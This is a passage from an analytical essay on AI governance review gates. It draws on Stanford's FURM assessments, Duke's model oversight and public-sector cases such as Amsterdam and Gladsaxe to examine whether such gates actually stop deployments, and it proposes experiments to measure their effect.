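A manager who faces hostile press coverage, a lawsuit and a restless city council may want to drop a system without admitting defeat, and a review makes that possible. The official reason for stopping will then be technical or financial, and the minutes will show a committee weighing the evidence, even though the committee would have approved the same system without the outside pressure.

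This explanation predicts that stops will cluster after bad publicity, and that two systems with similar results will fare differently if only one makes the news. Several earlier cases seem to fit this pattern. Axon ignored its ethics board's vote on armed drones but backed down after a public dispute, and Oregon halted its child maltreatment model two weeks after a critical news story.

Redden and colleagues studied 61 systems, 12 of which ended partly because of a critical review by a government body. Almost all of those 12 also received critical media coverage. Formal reviews therefore rarely ended a system by themselves, at least among the known cases.

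Bad press and damning reviews may occur together because bad press prompts a review, because a damning review generates bad press, or because a system that performs terribly attracts both. The researchers also found many of their cases by searching press reports, so they were less likely to find reviews that quietly ended a system. Dates would help separate these explanations. If the first critical article usually came out before anyone commissioned the review, pressure is the better explanation.

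Some gates have stopped projects that had attracted little or no publicity. Google's committee, for example, turned down a lending project that outsiders learned about only later. Other projects survived a campaign against them, at least for a while. Orlando's police asked to continue testing Amazon's face recognition within weeks of the civil liberties campaign against it.

A committee may refuse a system because its members expect bad headlines. Cases like this, where the pressure hasn't arrived yet, are the hardest for outsiders to attribute to either the formal gate or outside pressure. Amsterdam's alderman partly explained his decision by the criticism he would have faced. Both probably contributed, since the gate made him look at the results and the expected criticism made him care about them.

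### Six proposals at Stanford

Hospitals provide some of the few published counts of how many AI systems pass a formal gate. Stanford Health Care in California requires a review of every AI system proposed for use there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes this review, called a FURM assessment (for "fair, useful and reliable AI models"), and reports the results of the first six assessments.

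The assessment has three stages, and the main go/no-go decision comes in the first. The hospital's data science team defines the problem and draws a diagram of who would do what in response to the model. It then runs a simulation to estimate how much good the model would do given the staff available. A model that correctly flags 50 patients a day is much less useful if the clinic can see only ten. Finance staff estimate the costs and income, and an ethics team interviews developers, clinicians and patients. A committee of senior managers reads the report and decides whether the proposal advances. Later stages cover the technical work, a silent trial, a live trial and monitoring.

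| Proposed use | Patients a year | Financial projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and billing codes for inpatients | About 35,000 | Pays for itself | Advanced |
| Screening for narrowed arteries in the limbs | About 1,400 | Pays for itself | Advanced |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from existing scans | About 5,800 | Pays for itself | Did not advance, no reason given |
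| Detecting sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside money | Did not advance, cost of missed cases too high relative to the benefit |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside money | Did not advance, outreach nurses too expensive |
| Screening for a type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside money | Did not advance, too few patients for the cost |

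Two of the six proposals advanced. Four refusals out of six is a high rate for a gate of this kind, but with so few proposals, the result is compatible with a long-run refusal rate of anywhere from about 22% to 96%. One of the four, the calcium proposal, may also have been waiting rather than refused.

The decisions seem to follow the assessments. All three proposals that needed outside money stopped, and two of the three that would pay for themselves went ahead. This is some evidence that the gate affected the decisions, though a hospital without a formal gate might also have declined to hire nurses for a project that loses money.

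The ethical findings had less visible influence. The team warned that the billing tool could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs, but the tool advanced. The artery screening also advanced, although it was partly meant to catch more cases among women and people of colour and Stanford's data suggested that most of the people screened would be white. Callahan and colleagues say that a project can be worthwhile despite ethical problems if the hospital can monitor them or fix them by changing the workflow, which is a defensible position. But none of the reasons given for stopping a proposal was ethical, which is much what one would expect from Selbst's argument.

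The criteria were not fully fixed in advance. Callahan and colleagues describe an "emerging pattern" in what the committee considers a worthy project, which includes a large number of patients, sustainable finances and manageable ethical concerns. The calcium proposal would help four times as many patients as the artery screening and would also pay for itself, so it's unclear why it did worse. Its ethical problem was that nobody had settled who would be responsible for acting on the results. By January 2026 the hospital was trying to define value beforehand, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Its chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, distinguished "hard" value, such as income or shorter hospital stays, from "soft" value, such as doctors who are happier with their work. Soft value is real, but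 it's much easier to claim for a project than hard value.

Another Stanford project looks more like legitimation. The team was asked to review the use of GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. It skipped the simulation and financial projections and did only the ethical part, "so the project could proceed to a pilot phase". There may have been good reasons for this, since drafting messages is very different from predicting disease. But the wording suggests the pilot was planned from the start, and Callahan and colleagues don't count the project among the six.

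The hospital's capacity also affects the refusal rate. In 2024 the data science team could complete about one assessment a month, counting each stage separately, and aimed to take three to five projects a year to deployment. If each deployed project needed all three stages, three deployments would use nine of the year's 12 assessments and leave room for only three proposals that went no further. A team with this plan needs a fair share of its proposals to succeed. The hospital's team also looks for problems that AI could solve, so it may assess ideas it encouraged.

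### Fifty-two models at Duke

The review programme at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina covers predictive models from development until they go out of use. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model based on systematic review* describes the programme's checkpoints as regulatory stop points. According to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*, a main committee and three specialist subcommittees review, approve and manage the models.

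*A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme was managing 52 models, having started to add them in January 2021. This is not a count of approvals, because the programme oversees models that are still in development, and some of the 52 might never reach a patient. The number also leaves out any model that the committee turned away. A programme managing 52 models could have rejected one proposal, a refusal rate of 2%, or 100, a rate of 66%.

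*Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* describes a later guide from Duke that sets out standard criteria for reviewing algorithms and the evidence developers need to provide for each. The guide was meant to make local reviews more objective. With criteria like these, an outsider could at least check whether a model that failed them went ahead anyway.

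Government inventories have the opposite problem from Duke's figure. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists 72 uses as retired, about 20% of its total, but the label doesn't show how many of them a gate stopped. Calculating a refusal rate requires the number of projects that reached a particular gate and the number it stopped, and very few organisations publish both.

### Why a refusal rate is not an effect

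Even a perfect count of refusals wouldn't show how much a gate matters. It would include projects that would have failed anyway, for example because the data were too poor, and it would miss ideas that staff never submitted because they knew the reviewers were strict. Suppose a department has 100 ideas for AI systems, and staff abandon 20 that they would otherwise have submitted and deployed. The gate prevented those 20 deployments, but none of them would appear in the count.

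| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 100 | 100 |
| Abandoned because staff expected a refusal | 0 | 20 |
| Reviewed at the gate | 100 | 80 |
| Refused | 30 | 4 |
| **Refusal rate** | **30%** | **5%** |
| Refused, but would have failed anyway | 27 | 1 |
| **Systems kept out of use by the gate** | **3** | **23** |

Judged by refusal rates alone, Department A's gate looks six times as strict as Department B's, but it keeps out only three systems that staff would otherwise have used. Department B's gate keeps out 23 such systems, 20 of which do not appear in its records.

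The table leaves out projects that improve. At Stanford, HEAL-AI's *Our Process* explains that ethics reviewers coach the people behind a proposal to make "the strongest possible case" for it. The reviewers then submit their report to the committee, and "sometimes" help the organisation say no. Coaching is a benefit of the gate if it makes a system safer, but it does harm if it only makes the paperwork more persuasive. It lowers the refusal rate in both cases, so we can't tell from the rate whether the coaching helped.

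Refused projects can also return. Callahan and colleagues say that the team always discusses what changes could lead to a different recommendation, and that the cancer proposal might become affordable if it covered more types of cancer. If the expanded proposal passed, the project would count as one refusal and one approval, a refusal rate of 50% even though it went ahead.

A project may also never reach the formal gate. Selbst cites a 2021 news report in which Canada's privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted the federal rules when it used AI. If a department avoids the questionnaire for its riskiest systems, its record will look reassuring because it covers only the less risky ones.

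A gate can be worth having even if it only stops projects that would have failed anyway, because it can stop them sooner. Callahan and colleagues put the cost of integrating one model into a hospital's work at over $200,000. If Stanford had integrated the three proposals it stopped on cost grounds and then abandoned them, it would have lost more than $600,000. But a gate that stops many projects may be doing harm. If 15 of the 23 systems Department B kept out would have helped people, its staff have become too cautious.

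### Why some gates have more force than others

The same duty can have a large effect in one organisation and almost none in another. Selbst discusses two bodies of research that seem to disagree about why. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied how companies handle privacy and argued that they take it more seriously once it becomes part of their ordinary analysis of business risk. Edelman's work suggests that the same process distorts the law, because managers keep the parts that suit the business and drop the rest.

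A gate should have the most effect when it covers a risk the organisation already worries about. Ari Waldman found that companies take data security more seriously than their customers' privacy, because a security failure has a clearer effect on profits. Translating a legal duty into business terms would therefore help with security but might do very little for privacy.

The public cases in earlier sections follow a similar pattern. MOPAC's stated reasons were competition, value and affordability. Stanford's were mostly about cost. Gladsaxe needed a legal exemption and didn't get it. The Dutch teams wrote much better assessments of privacy than of human rights in general. The law requires privacy assessments in high-risk cases, and a regulator can enforce that requirement. Organisations have departments that know how to answer questions about money and legality and have the standing to object,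 but often nobody is responsible for asking whether it is fair to investigate 34 more blameless people.

In two exceptions, the West Midlands ethics committee advised rejecting the violence model partly because of what it might do to young people, and Google's committee turned down a potentially lucrative market over possible discrimination. Both committees had members whose job was to raise such concerns. This suggests that a practical remedy is to make a named person responsible for each thing the gate is supposed to protect.

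Hiring outside assessors wouldn't necessarily make a review independent. Selbst points out that they would depend on business from the companies they assess, and might get more of it by being friendly. A public body that pays its own reviewer creates a milder version of the same problem.

### Judging a single case

Nobody can rerun a project without its gate, but five questions give a reasonable idea of whether the gate mattered.

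If the rule was written after the result, whoever made the decision could have chosen a rule to fit it. A rule that sets a number is better than one that states a general aim, because people can argue for years about whether a system was "fair".

It matters whether the committee reviewing a system can block its deployment. An advisory committee can still influence the decision, but then one has to explain why the person with the power to decide listened to it.

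A report released after a decision can't have caused it, although the people involved may have seen early results.

Whether the project would have ended without the gate is the most important question and the hardest to answer. It helps to find out whether the team still wanted to continue and had the money to do so, and whether a similar project elsewhere survived without a gate.

*Were the reasons published?* Publication lets outsiders check the answers to the other four questions and makes it harder for people to change their reasons later, but it gives little evidence of what caused the decision.

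| Case | Rule first? | Power to refuse? | Evidence first? | Ended anyway? | Reasons published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Partly: written aims, but no known numbers | Yes, the alderman | Yes, the pilot results | Probably not soon: the team wanted another 12 months | Yes |
| West Midlands violence model, second version | Partly: the committee had asked for a comparison with current practice | No, advice only | Partly: early indications, no full comparison | Unclear | Yes by the committee, barely by the police |
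| New Zealand study of newborns | None known | Yes, the minister | No: the study was supposed to produce it | Possibly: an ethics committee might have refused | Yes, about eight months later |
| Gladsaxe child welfare model | Yes, data protection law | Yes, the authorities | Accuracy mattered little to a legal question | Possibly, given the public uproar | Gladsaxe gave no further explanation |
| Police contract with Palantir in London | Yes, spending and procurement rules | Yes, MOPAC | Yes, on cost and competition | Probably not: the police had conditionally approved it | Yes |
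| Google's lending project | None known | Yes, the committee | Partly: evidence about past lending, but no model to test | Probably not, given the size of the market | Only later, through a news agency |

The London contract is the clearest case of a gate changing an outcome, but it is also the case least related to AI. The gate affected only that purchase, since the police are still looking for a similar system.

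In Amsterdam, the alderman stopped a team that would have carried on. There was no numerical limit for bias, so a different alderman could have let the team continue. The gate required a decision but did not determine what it would be, and most gates may not be able to do more than that.

The New Zealand study shows that a decision can change the outcome without relying much on evidence from the system, because the minister stopped the work that would have produced that evidence. People who see gates as a way to bring evidence into decisions should count this as a failure, but those who think some experiments are wrong regardless of their results can reasonably count it as a success.

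In the West Midlands, the committee did most of what a good reviewer should do, but the police's brief explanation for the pause doesn't show whether the committee's advice caused it.

Gladsaxe is the hardest case to attribute to one cause. The legal gate would have been enough to stop the model, and the public uproar might have been enough too. When either of two causes would have been enough, asking what would have happened without one of them is misleading, because the outcome stays the same and each cause looks unimportant.

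None of the six cases fits pure legitimation, but this is a result of how they were chosen. In all six, the project was stopped, and a gate that exists for show will mostly appear in the records of projects that went ahead. Testing the legitimation explanation would require asking the same questions about approved projects, starting with those that had poor results.

### A study that could settle it

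The most direct test would be an experiment. A national government could ask every department to register its ideas for AI systems as soon as staff start working on them. Independent experts would rate each idea's likely benefits and risks, and keep the ratings secret. The government would then randomly send half of the projects to a gate that could reject them and half to a review that could only give advice. Two years later, researchers would count the systems in use from each group and measure how well they worked.

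Early registration would capture the ideas that staff abandon before any review, like the 20 in Department B. The experts' ratings would show whether a binding gate stops the weak projects or just more projects. If both groups ended up with the same systems in use, the power to refuse would have made no difference, though the advice might still have been useful.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose departments deploy 70% of projects after advice alone and 55% after a binding review. Detecting that difference would take about 170 projects in each group, by the rule of thumb for pilots given earlier. At one assessment a month, Stanford would need 28 years. A national government, or a group of several hundred hospitals, could finish in two or three years.

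Some officials would object to letting risky projects avoid a binding review. The government could meet much of this objection by keeping every existing legal requirement and randomising only the extra gate, and only for moderate-risk projects. Departments may also talk to each other, so that teams in the advice group copy the habits of teams whose projects can be refused. Randomising whole departments would reduce this problem but would require many more departments.

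A cheaper experiment could test whether reviewers respond to evidence. Researchers would give them files about an invented system that are identical except for the reported precision, which is 70% in half of the files and 30% in the other half. If reviewers refuse 30% of the strong proposals and 60% of the weak ones, about 45 reviewers for each version would probably be enough to detect the difference. Equal refusal rates would strongly support the idea that the procedure is for show. A difference would prove less, because a reviewer who answers honestly in an exercise may decide differently when the chief executive wants the system.

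Researchers could also study gates that apply only above a fixed limit. In London, they could compare police technology contracts just above £500,000, which need MOPAC's approval, with those just below. In Canada, they could compare systems that score just above 75% on the federal questionnaire, which need ministers' approval, with those just below. Projects this close to the limit should be similar in other ways, so the gate would probably explain any difference in how many go ahead.

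The weakness is that departments can aim for the easier side of the limit. A police force can split a contract in two to stay under the limit, and a Canadian department fills in its own questionnaire. But an unusual number of projects just short of the limit would also be informative, because staff would hardly go to the trouble of avoiding a gate they thought was a formality.

A government could measure the effect of outside pressure by publishing a randomly chosen half of its completed assessments a month before the deployment decision and the rest a month after. All of the assessments would still become public. If early publication led to many more refusals, outside pressure would explain much of a gate's effect, and the easiest way to strengthen a gate would be to publish its evidence before the decision.
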